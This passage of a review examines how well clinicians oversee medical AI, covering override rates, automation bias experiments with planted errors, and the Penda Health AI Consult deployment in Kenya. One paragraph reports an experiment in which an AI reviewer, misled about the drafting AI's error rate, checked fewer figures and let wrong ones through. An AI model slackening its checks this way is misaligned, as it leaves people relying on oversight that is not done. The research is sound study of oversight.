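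In the 5% example, *q* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.0474. Review is worthwhile only if preventing one error justifies more than about 385 reviews, which would take clinicians over 38 hours at six minutes each. That time could be justified to prevent a missed cancer, but not to prevent a clumsy sentence in a letter.

The model also treats the probabilities as fixed, although people may check less as the AI improves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon that found that vigilance is harder to encourage when AI is more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows mathematically that if reviewers' pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping them working grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

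That second paper uses a formula much like the one above but leaves out wrong overrides, which amounts to setting *f* to zero. Review then cuts 50 wrong results to about 28 and 10 to about 6, and can never add to them. Whether reviewing accurate AI does harm therefore depends on how often clinicians override correct outputs, which a hospital would need to measure.

If clinicians become less vigilant, *f* may fall as well as *d*. If clinicians at the 1% clinic detect only 20% of errors but wrongly override just 0.2% of correct outputs, about 10.5 wrong results remain. Review then has almost no effect, as one would expect if clinicians click "approve" without looking.

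How carefully people check an AI's work also depends on how accurate they believe it is. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs drafted by another AI. When the reviewer was told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Clinicians may not react like an AI with explicit costs in its instructions, but a hospital that advertises its software as almost infallible is taking a similar risk.

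More suspicion can make review worse. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for evidence of a problem and intervenes when there seems to be enough. A reviewer who needs less evidence will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. Suppose this raises *d* from 0.6 to 0.8 and *f* from 2% to 4%. If 20% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, review leaves about 117 wrong results instead of 130. If 5% are wrong, it leaves about 59, more than the 50 there would be without review.

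Finally, the model works only when the decision has a right answer. In a preference-sensitive decision, a surgeon may override the software because the patient wants to keep her breast, and neither the surgeon nor the software has made an error.

### How a hospital could measure its oversight

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that declaring that oversight exists doesn't prove it. To check whether it does, a hospital would need to record the clinician's initial decision before they see the AI's output, then the output, then the final decision. It would also need to establish the right answer later, for example from a biopsy or from experts who don't know which decision came from whom.

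| Initial decision | AI output | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted a wrong output |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician rejected a right output |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither prevented the error |

Suppose that in 40 of a clinic's cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor switched to the AI's answer in 10 of them. In another 100 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the doctor switched in 60. The software improved care overall, since helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by 50. But a single accuracy figure would hide that doctors gave up a correct answer in a quarter of the cases where only they were right.

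In the last row of the table, the AI confirms the clinician's mistake, which is easy to overlook because agreement looks like success. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues estimating that clinicians uncritically accept such confirmation in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

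Researchers don't often measure people's performance, actions and attitudes together when they study AI-assisted medical decisions. In the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, only 11% of the studies covered all three. How well people performed with AI was measured in 73% of the studies, and what they did with its advice in 40%, usually by whether they agreed with the AI or changed their decisions.

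A busy clinic can't ask clinicians for an initial decision in every case, but it could ask for one in a random sample. It could also run the software silently for a few months. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the software processes current cases but nobody treating the patients sees its outputs. This lets the clinic measure the software's error rate and record what clinicians decide without it. Once the software goes live, the clinic can log when clinicians accept, edit or override its outputs, as well as their workload.

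Review time is easy to record but can be misleading. Approving an AI's reading of a complex scan in three seconds is a bad sign, but ten minutes may only mean that the doctor left the page open while doing something else. Comparing the time doctors spend on outputs that turn out to be right and wrong would be more informative. If they spend no longer on the wrong ones, they may not be noticing anything unusual about them.

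Oversight is harder to measure when errors are rare. With an error rate of 1%, 1,000 cases contain about ten errors, and if clinicians catch six, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A hospital would need to audit 299 outputs and find no mistakes to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 1%, according to a standard formula that Lijo uses. Hospitals can pool data or, as researchers do in experiments, plant known errors and count how many the clinicians catch.

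### Why the override rate says little by itself

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that clinicians reject or change. It does not show whether those decisions were correct, though it is tempting to use because most software records it automatically. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and clinicians at each override 40, a rate of 4%. In the first hospital, all 40 overridden outputs were wrong and the clinicians correct them, so 10 wrong results remain. In the second, all 40 were right, so the overrides increase the number of wrong results from 50 to 90.

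A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are ignoring an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on an alert for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which clinicians overrode in 742 of 1,243 cases (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, they gave one of three reasons: they would repeat the measurement (283), review the patient's chart (188) or discuss it with the patient (179). Unless the hospital checks whether they did what they said, it can't tell whether these overrides were good care or a quick way to dismiss the alert.

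Overriding an alert is sometimes the right response because the alert itself is faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant to make staff verify a patient's home medication on admission to hospital, but also fired when an outpatient doctor opened the record. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* likewise warns against equating overrides with unsafe care, and recommends also tracking the reasons for overrides, response times and later patient safety.

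The best way to judge overrides is to have experts review a sample, as the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did with 1,000 alerts. They should also review some accepted outputs, because a hospital that examines only overrides will miss the errors that clinicians let through. The override rate is still useful as a warning. If it suddenly falls from 8% to 1%, the hospital should investigate whether the software has improved or clinicians have stopped reading its outputs.

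### Is clinicians' oversight largely symbolic?

In June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in a *Lancet* Viewpoint that human-in-the-loop oversight serves "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection" (summary reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). They give three reasons: AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale; oversight that assumes a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once; and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the software's output.

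The second reason involves a problem that better working conditions for individual clinicians wouldn't solve. Suppose software misses 4% of cancers in most women but 8% in older women from one ethnic minority. A doctor who sees a few such patients a year would have almost no chance of noticing the difference, however carefully she examined each scan, so someone has to compare results across many patients.

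On the third reason, *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2026) also concludes that a growing body of research shows that physicians are poorly prepared to ensure that AI is safe and effective for each patient.

But not all clinical review is "symbolic". If it were, *d·a·i* would be close to zero everywhere, and in some places it clearly isn't. In the deployment that Chen and colleagues cite, 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations did not reach the final documentation. Clinicians in the Shared CAIRE simulations refused to sign off on decisions without seeing the patient. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, which fits this evidence better. A check that stops about 40% of errors may still be worth having, even though it is a poor final safeguard.

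Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is co-reasoning, in which the AI is one contributor to clinical deliberation. This could encourage doctors to challenge the software's output instead of just approving it, but deliberation takes time, and lack of time was part of the original complaint. A model that adopts the clinician's mistakes, as some did in Lopez and colleagues' tests, would also add little to the discussion.

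The second is community-owned governance with the authority to suspend harmful systems. Liu and Liu similarly suggest that when patients can't avoid a high-impact AI system, representatives of those affected should have formal powers, within the law, to demand reconsideration or pause the system. A community body could stop the hospital from using the cancer software until someone fixed the higher miss rate. It couldn't stop a wrong insulin dose tonight, so the clinician's check would still be needed. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their proposals still need evaluation.

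The third remedy would move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. This makes sense insofar as those organisations decide how much time clinicians have and whether the stop button works. But it could also make clinicians less attentive. Sterz and colleagues note that feeling accountable can make people more attentive, though it can also make them afraid to override. The effect would depend largely on how much responsibility clinicians kept.

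Abulibdeh and colleagues are probably most persuasive about low- and middle-income countries, where many clinicians have enormous patient loads. They call oversight that depends on continuous human availability "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" there. People interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* nonetheless considered human validation indispensable, partly because developers often train models on data from rich countries. Both could be right, because clinicians may have the least time for local review in the places that most need it, where the software fits the patients least. Requiring a clinician with a hundred people waiting to approve every output won't create the time to examine them. This is one reason some people would drop case-by-case review for certain tasks.

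## Automation complacency: how it works and what experiments with planted errors show

People check a system less carefully once it has been right many times in a row, so more time would not solve the whole problem. AHRQ notes that the human-in-the-loop model relies on people to review effectively and consistently, and that they don't always do so. Psychologists studied why this happens in pilots and plant operators long before hospitals bought AI. More recently, researchers have tested doctors by deliberately giving them wrong AI advice.

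### Why attention moves away

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the older research, attributes complacency to how people direct their attention, not to laziness. Someone who oversees an automated system usually has other work to do, and complacency appears when those manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants had to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and supervise an automated engine monitor at the same time. They missed far more of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When watching the monitor was their only task, they caught most failures.

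The same thing could happen to a radiologist who starts using software that marks lung nodules. At first she searches every scan herself and then looks at the marks. After several hundred scans, she has hardly ever found anything that the software missed. Emergency scans are waiting and the phone keeps ringing, so she begins to look mainly at the marks. The software is usually right, so nothing goes wrong and she has no sign that she is searching less of each scan. When the software finally misses a nodule, it is in a part of the scan that she no longer searches.

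Rare errors are the hardest to notice because the software is right so often that a full search seems unnecessary. If it misses a nodule in one scan out of 200, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day will encounter about one miss a week, among 199 scans with no such miss.

Patients may be better off with more accurate software, even if people check it less. If the software misreads 5% of scans and the radiologist catches 60% of its errors, 2% of scans are still misread. If the software's error rate falls to 1%, she could stop checking and only 1% would be misread. Complacency casts more doubt on the claim that human checking is what keeps patients safe than on the benefit of more accurate software.

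A missed error doesn't prove that the reviewer was complacent. A doctor with ten things to watch has to check some of them less often, and even if she divides her attention sensibly, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the software fails. To call her complacent, we would need to show that she checked the software less often than its error rate and the stakes justified.

### Complacency and bias compared

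Three doctors might approve a mammogram that the software has wrongly labelled "normal". The first skims the image and never looks at the corner with the tumour. The second sees an irregular mass but assumes the label is correct. The third also sees the mass but, having read the label, looks only for features that suggest it is harmless.

The first doctor is complacent because she didn't check properly, and the second is biased because she gave the advice too much weight. The third is somewhere in between, because the advice changed both what she looked for and what she concluded. Parasuraman and Manzey have cases like hers in mind when they argue that bias also depends on attention.

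All three doctors give the same final answer, so an experiment that records only final answers can't tell them apart. Researchers would have to track the doctors' eye movements, log which images they opened, or ask for their opinion before showing them the software's. Most experiments on medical AI don't do this, so they can show that doctors followed wrong advice but not why.

Asking clinicians about their confidence gives a partial view of complacency. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) read mammograms first alone and then with AI. The AI changed their final category in only 9.7% of readings but changed their confidence in 19.2%, usually upwards. When only their confidence changed, the residents attributed this to trust in the AI, rather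 than to re-examining a finding, in 83.4% of cases. Readers who become more confident without re-examining the image have less reason to check it again later.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and skin lesions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Researchers who plant errors in AI advice still compare their results with those of this experiment.

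On the 12 mammograms where the AI suggested the wrong grade, the least experienced radiologists chose the right grade 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. When the AI's suggestion was right, all three groups chose the right grade around 80% of the time.

The difference between 80% and 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions presumably raised scores above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. If the least experienced group would have graded 60% of the images correctly without help, wrong suggestions lowered its score by 40 points, but if it would have graded only 35% correctly, the drop was 15 points. The radiologists didn't read the same images without suggestions, so we can't tell how large the drop was.

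GPs showed a similar weakness with skin lesions in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), an online survey of 50 GPs that used a fictitious AI tool. Here the researchers did record the GPs' diagnoses before showing them the AI's advice. Correct advice raised the GPs' accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of GPs correctly disagreed with the diagnosis, and only 14% chose the right management plan. GPs who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice.

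Another study from 2021, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, randomized physicians to read cases with or without a list of possible diagnoses from an AI. The AI was wrong in half the cases. Physicians who saw the list gave significantly more diagnoses that matched it. Senior physicians and those who said they didn't trust AI were more reluctant to adopt its diagnoses.

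### Trainees who graded correctly and still followed the AI

Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists graded images, but patients are affected by the decisions that follow. Atman and colleagues therefore asked 20 radiology residents in Turkey to grade each case on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging, and to recommend a plan, such as a biopsy, a follow-up scan in a few months or ordinary yearly screening.

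ChatGPT wrote the 15 fictional cases as imaging reports, and two radiologists checked them and agreed on the right answers. Each case had two versions, one with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" that fitted the case and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Every resident saw each case once, and half of all readings came with a wrong estimate.

| Share of correct answers | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
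|---|---|---|
| Grade, early-stage residents | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Plan, early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Grade, advanced residents | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Plan, advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents did worst when the case described a cancer and the AI's estimate was too low. They chose the right plan in 12 of 25 of these readings, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate for a cancer was right. The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, hardly changed their answers.

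In 19.4% of the readings where residents graded the case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose the plan that fitted that estimate. Atman and colleagues suggest that these residents hand over responsibility for the decision to the AI because they find its number reassuring. This failure differs from overlooking a tumour, and asking residents to look more carefully wouldn't fix it because they had already interpreted the findings correctly.

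Atman and colleagues go further and argue that trainees judge independently when they grade but defer to the AI when they plan. They report that the reverse pattern, a wrong grade with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, but this doesn't fit their other figures. When given wrong estimates, residents got 93 grades and 101 plans right out of 150. If 18 of the 93 correct grades (19.4%) came with a wrong plan, at most 75 readings had both right, so at least 26 (17%) had a wrong grade and a right plan. That would make the reverse pattern at least as common as a correct grade with a wrong plan, the pattern they emphasize.

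The residents also seemed to sense when an estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI was 4 out of 5 for correct estimates and 2 for wrong ones. Among early-stage residents it fell only to 3, which suggests they were unsure whether to believe the AI or themselves.

The results for Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced readers conflict with the idea that enough training protects doctors. The two studies may have differed because Atman and colleagues' residents read written descriptions of the findings, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had to find and interpret the signs in an image. An advanced resident could therefore notice that a low risk didn't match the description. Atman and colleagues' result could also be partly luck, since each group had only ten residents.

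### Doctors who saw the evidence against the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice might learn from what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time, and an AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as low in sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

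The AI's classification was worthless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low sensitivity | True value for both groups |
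|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a meaningless label. If they had treated the second group as often as the first, about five more of its 30 patients would have recovered. After the experiment, they still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug. In the second experiment, the physicians came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

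This is partly because following the advice limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. Their judgements of 69.5 and 67.6 are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so many of them may have reported how often treated patients got better without comparing them with the untreated ones. But this can't explain why they gave a lower rating to the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often. The label seems to have influenced that judgement.

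Still, the evidence that each physician saw in the first experiment was weaker than Vinas and colleagues imply. An average physician would have seen about 19 of 27 treated patients recover in one group and 12 of 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance could easily create or hide a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points, so a physician who trusted the AI at the start had some reason to keep believing in a modest difference between the groups. The physicians' judgments in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because they rated the drug's effectiveness so far from zero that the recoveries should have raised serious doubts.

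Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the only expert source available could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But Vinas and colleagues argue that the physicians' judgements of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they had watched.

### Physicians trained to question AI

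Early-stage residents may follow AI because they don't know enough medicine, and the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had no knowledge to use. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports on doctors who did know the medicine and had also learned about AI's weaknesses. The 44 physicians, from several institutions in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

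Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. A randomly chosen half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations.

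Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the participating physicians' first-choice diagnoses, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

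These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors lowered scores only on the three altered ones, the loss on those three was about 28 points, twice the average. Some physicians also never consulted the recommendations, so the loss among those who did would be larger still.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a behavioural nudge for 72 AI-trained physicians.)

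### Is it a bias towards machines?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that Qazi and colleagues' result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias towards machines. Doctors also make more mistakes when they receive a wrong lab result or a misleading referral letter, and nobody concludes that they are biased towards laboratories or letters. The trial compared right and wrong advice from the same AI, so the difference between the groups shows that the content of the advice mattered, but not whether the source mattered too.

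To settle the question, a trial would need one group that receives the same wrong advice from a colleague and another that receives no advice. The difference in performance between these two groups would measure the ordinary effect of wrong information. Any further loss in the group misled by the AI would measure the effect of the advice coming from a machine.

For example, physicians might score 80% without advice and 65% with wrong advice from the AI. If physicians given wrong advice by a colleague scored 66%, nearly all of the harm would come from the wrong information, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If that group scored 77%, most of the harm would come from physicians believing a machine more readily than a colleague.

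The researchers would have to describe the colleague as about as reliable as the AI. Otherwise, physicians might follow the AI more often because they reasonably expect it to be right more often. Adding two groups that receive correct advice, one from the AI and one from the colleague, would show whether physicians are more willing to follow the AI in general or only fail to notice its mistakes.

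An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues gives the reply some indirect support. They gave members of the public much the same task, but didn't describe the classification as the work of an AI. Those participants also gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and judged it more effective for them. So the pattern doesn't depend on people believing a machine chose the labels. But the two studies involved different people, and neither randomly assigned participants to be told different sources for the labels, so a smaller effect of attributing them to an AI could have gone unnoticed.

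The reply seems right about what the trial can prove, but it matters less for patient safety than it might appear. If a doctor fails to catch an AI error that she was supposed to catch, the patient who gets the wrong treatment is no better off for the fact that the doctor would have believed a colleague too. The definition of automation bias also doesn't require people to treat human advice differently.

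If doctors are too trusting of machines in particular, a hospital could teach them about the AI's failures or present its output less impressively. If any confident wrong answer would mislead them as much, such measures may do little, and the hospital would do better to ask for the doctor's own opinion before showing the AI's, or to reduce the number of wrong answers.

### What planted errors can show about practice

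In all four main experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

| Experiment | Participants | Material | How often the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Mammograms | 12 of 50 suggestions |
| Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents | Written imaging reports | Half of all readings |
| Vinas and colleagues | 223 physicians | Invented patients and disease | The labels carried no information |
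| Qazi and colleagues | 44 AI-trained physicians | Written cases | 3 of 6 recommendations in one group |

Researchers plant errors because real ones can be rare. If a tool errs in 1% of cases, a radiologist would need to read about 1,200 cases to encounter 12 errors.

Doctors who notice a few mistakes early in an experiment may become suspicious and check everything that follows. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, includes ten that described over-reliance or related biases and others that found clinicians trusted AI too little. It also found that trust sometimes collapsed after people saw an AI make errors, even when its performance stayed within the expected range. An experiment with many errors may therefore underestimate the share of errors doctors would miss in a clinic where the AI is nearly always right.

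None of the four experiments gave participants competing work either, although Qazi and colleagues set a time limit. In the attention account, a usually reliable system and competing tasks are the two most important conditions. These experiments are therefore mainly evidence about automation bias, or about wrong information in general, and only weak evidence about complacency. Working outside medicine, Wickens and colleagues came closer to the relevant situation by studying the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly.

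Other features of the experiments could exaggerate the problem. A doctor who reads a written case can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose the error. No real patient is at risk, so participants may try less hard. Their trust in the AI may also be justified by experience. A physician who has found GPT-4o right nine times out of ten can reasonably give its answers a lot of weight, and an experiment that secretly makes it wrong half the time will mislead her even if her trust was well calibrated.

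Doctors may catch fewer real errors than planted ones. Researchers choose the planted errors, while real ones tend to occur in difficult or unusual cases, where doctors are also more likely to go wrong. However, some real errors are so absurd that anyone would notice them. Errors in drafted messages to patients, which Biro and colleagues studied in 2025, can be hard to notice because the draft may simply leave out a warning, in which case nothing on the screen looks wrong.

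Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed evidence of this kind and concluded that it doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. He classes simulated reading experiments, and trials that lack the comparison group their conclusions need, as "signals" that suggest hypotheses for further research. Any claim about how often doctors miss AI errors in practice belongs in the same category. For example, the least experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment missed 80% of the software's mistakes, but this doesn't show that a hospital's radiologists will miss the same share.

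There is much better support for the weaker claim that qualified doctors can follow wrong advice in a large share of cases, even when they have the relevant information in front of them and know they are supposed to judge for themselves. This happened with images, written cases and invented patients, in several countries and with several kinds of supposed AI. A hospital therefore can't assume that a doctor who reviews a tool's output will catch its errors.

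The experiments do not show that doctors would do better without AI, either. They measure what happens when the advice is wrong, but the overall effect also depends on how often the advice is right and how much it helps when it is. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Such a tool can be worth using even if radiologists miss many of its errors.

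An experiment on complacency itself would need to resemble ordinary work more closely. Radiologists would read hundreds of scans over several weeks, with the usual interruptions and perhaps one planted error in every hundred scans. Some would read without AI, and eye-tracking would show whether those who missed an error had looked at the right place. With 50 radiologists reading 400 scans each, there would be 200 chances to see whether someone caught an error, but only four per radiologist.

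## How clinicians check AI output in working clinics, and what happens to their skills

The experiments with planted errors do not show whether clinicians catch more or fewer of an AI's errors in ordinary practice. Only studies of real care can show this, and few exist. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies of people and AI working together. Most concerned diagnosis, and many took place in controlled settings. Of the 140, 57 measured trust. Only 26 dealt with treatment decisions, and just four of those measured success by patient outcomes.

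Some of the most detailed evidence from real care comes from Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, where researchers have studied two versions of AI Consult.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

In the first version, clinical officers had to press a button to get advice from GPT-4o. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined its use between July and September 2024. Clinicians asked for advice in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these, comparing the clinician's first notes, the AI's advice and the final notes.

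The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the first notes (37%), most often because of an unsuitable drug. After the AI's advice, clinicians removed or reduced the risk in 118 cases. In 362 others, they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the AI.

The AI also gave potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the reviewed consultations. In this deployment, as mentioned earlier, 67 of 115 such recommendations reached the final notes. The same group of clinicians therefore relied on the AI too little in some cases and too much in others. Follow-up reviews found that none of the potentially harmful advice had led to an adverse patient outcome.

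Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). This comparison may be misleading. The researchers audited the cases with major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who never read the advice and left the notes unchanged would seem to have followed the harmful advice in such cases and rejected all the beneficial advice. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of consultations, so inertia could explain part of both figures.

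The reviewers also had to infer the AI's influence from the notes, and they had no comparison group of clinicians without AI. Still, the 362 cases are good evidence that clinicians who pressed the button for advice didn't always use it.

### Errors that remain in signed notes

In each of the 67 cases, a clinician left an AI error in a finished record. There is less evidence of this kind about AI scribes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes only 11 studies of administrative and documentation tools. In all of them, a professional had to review and sign off on the AI's output. Nine collected users' views or observed them at work, and only four compared the output with a correct answer. There is therefore more evidence about whether doctors like these tools than about how many errors remain after they sign.

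Checking a scribe's note depends partly on the doctor's memory of what the patient said. AHRQ points to the generation effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they produce it themselves, and suggests that clinicians who use scribes may recall fewer details about their patients. A doctor who reviews 20 notes in the evening may not remember that the fourth patient mentioned a penicillin allergy, so she may not notice if the scribe left it out.

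Researchers could measure how well doctors check these notes by comparing recordings of consultations with both the scribe's draft and the signed note. If the drafts contained 50 serious errors and 35 remained in the signed notes, the doctors' review would have removed 30%. Counting errors in the drafts alone would measure only the scribe's accuracy.

### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

In January 2025, Penda introduced the automatic version of AI Consult. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can still leave the plan unchanged.

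Override rates vary too much between alerts for a single typical figure to be useful. Clinicians overrode about 60% of the blood pressure alerts described earlier, but completely disregarded 23% of red alerts in the randomized trial of AI Consult.

How many of these decisions were appropriate depends on the standard used to judge them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), independent physicians rated visits without knowing what colour the AI had given each one. The figures below include visits where clinicians couldn't see the alerts but the software recorded what it would have shown.

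| Part of the visit | Share with a clinically meaningful error when the last signal was red | Share when it was green |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 33.6% |

Diagnostic errors were more than twice as common with a red signal about the diagnosis as with a green one. But the physicians found no meaningful diagnostic error in over half of the visits that ended with a red diagnosis signal, so leaving the diagnosis alone may have been reasonable. Clinicians could learn almost nothing from red signals about tests.

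Experts in the randomized trial judged the clinicians much more harshly, and considered most of their responses to red alerts unjustified. The two results may be compatible, because a clinician can ignore sensible advice without making a serious mistake. Physicians also disagree about what counts as an error. When two physicians rated the same visit for Korom and colleagues, they agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance.

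Frequent false alarms make it reasonable for clinicians to pay less attention to alerts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and an alert fires for 18 of these and for 10% of the safe ones. Clinicians then see 18 real warnings and 98 false ones. A clinician who dismisses every alert unread will be right 84% of the time, which makes that habit hard to unlearn.

A less sensitive alert can therefore protect more patients. Suppose the hospital raises the threshold so that the alert fires for only 16 dangerous prescriptions and 2% of the safe ones. Clinicians see about 36 alerts, nearly half of them real. If they act on all the real alerts, they stop 16 errors. If constant false alarms under the old setting had led them to act on only a third of the real alerts, they would have stopped six errors.

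Penda's early tests produced too many red alerts about details missing from patients' histories. Those details were often worth recording, but recording them all would have changed the clinic's way of working too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Another fault triggered a new alert whenever a clinician acknowledged an old one while still typing.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Some clinicians wrote their notes so late that patients had already collected their medicine when the alert appeared.

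### What happened when clinicians had to take alerts seriously

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the new version. For the first month, Penda trained these clinicians but didn't press them to follow the alerts. During that month, about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red signal unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference.

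Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The 16% and 13% reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors mentioned earlier come from this second period, when clinicians with the tool also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily have been chance.

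These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. This implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Even with the tool, then, about half of patients received treatment that the physicians considered seriously flawed.

The results suggest that how a clinic introduces an alert can matter as much as the software. But rewarding clinicians for clearing red alerts has a risk, because Penda's measure counts whether the alert went away, not whether the clinician was right to change the plan. A clinician could improve their score by deferring to a wrong alert or by rewording the notes. The physicians' ratings give some reassurance that care also improved, although they were based on notes written with the AI's help. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study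 and took part in the analysis.

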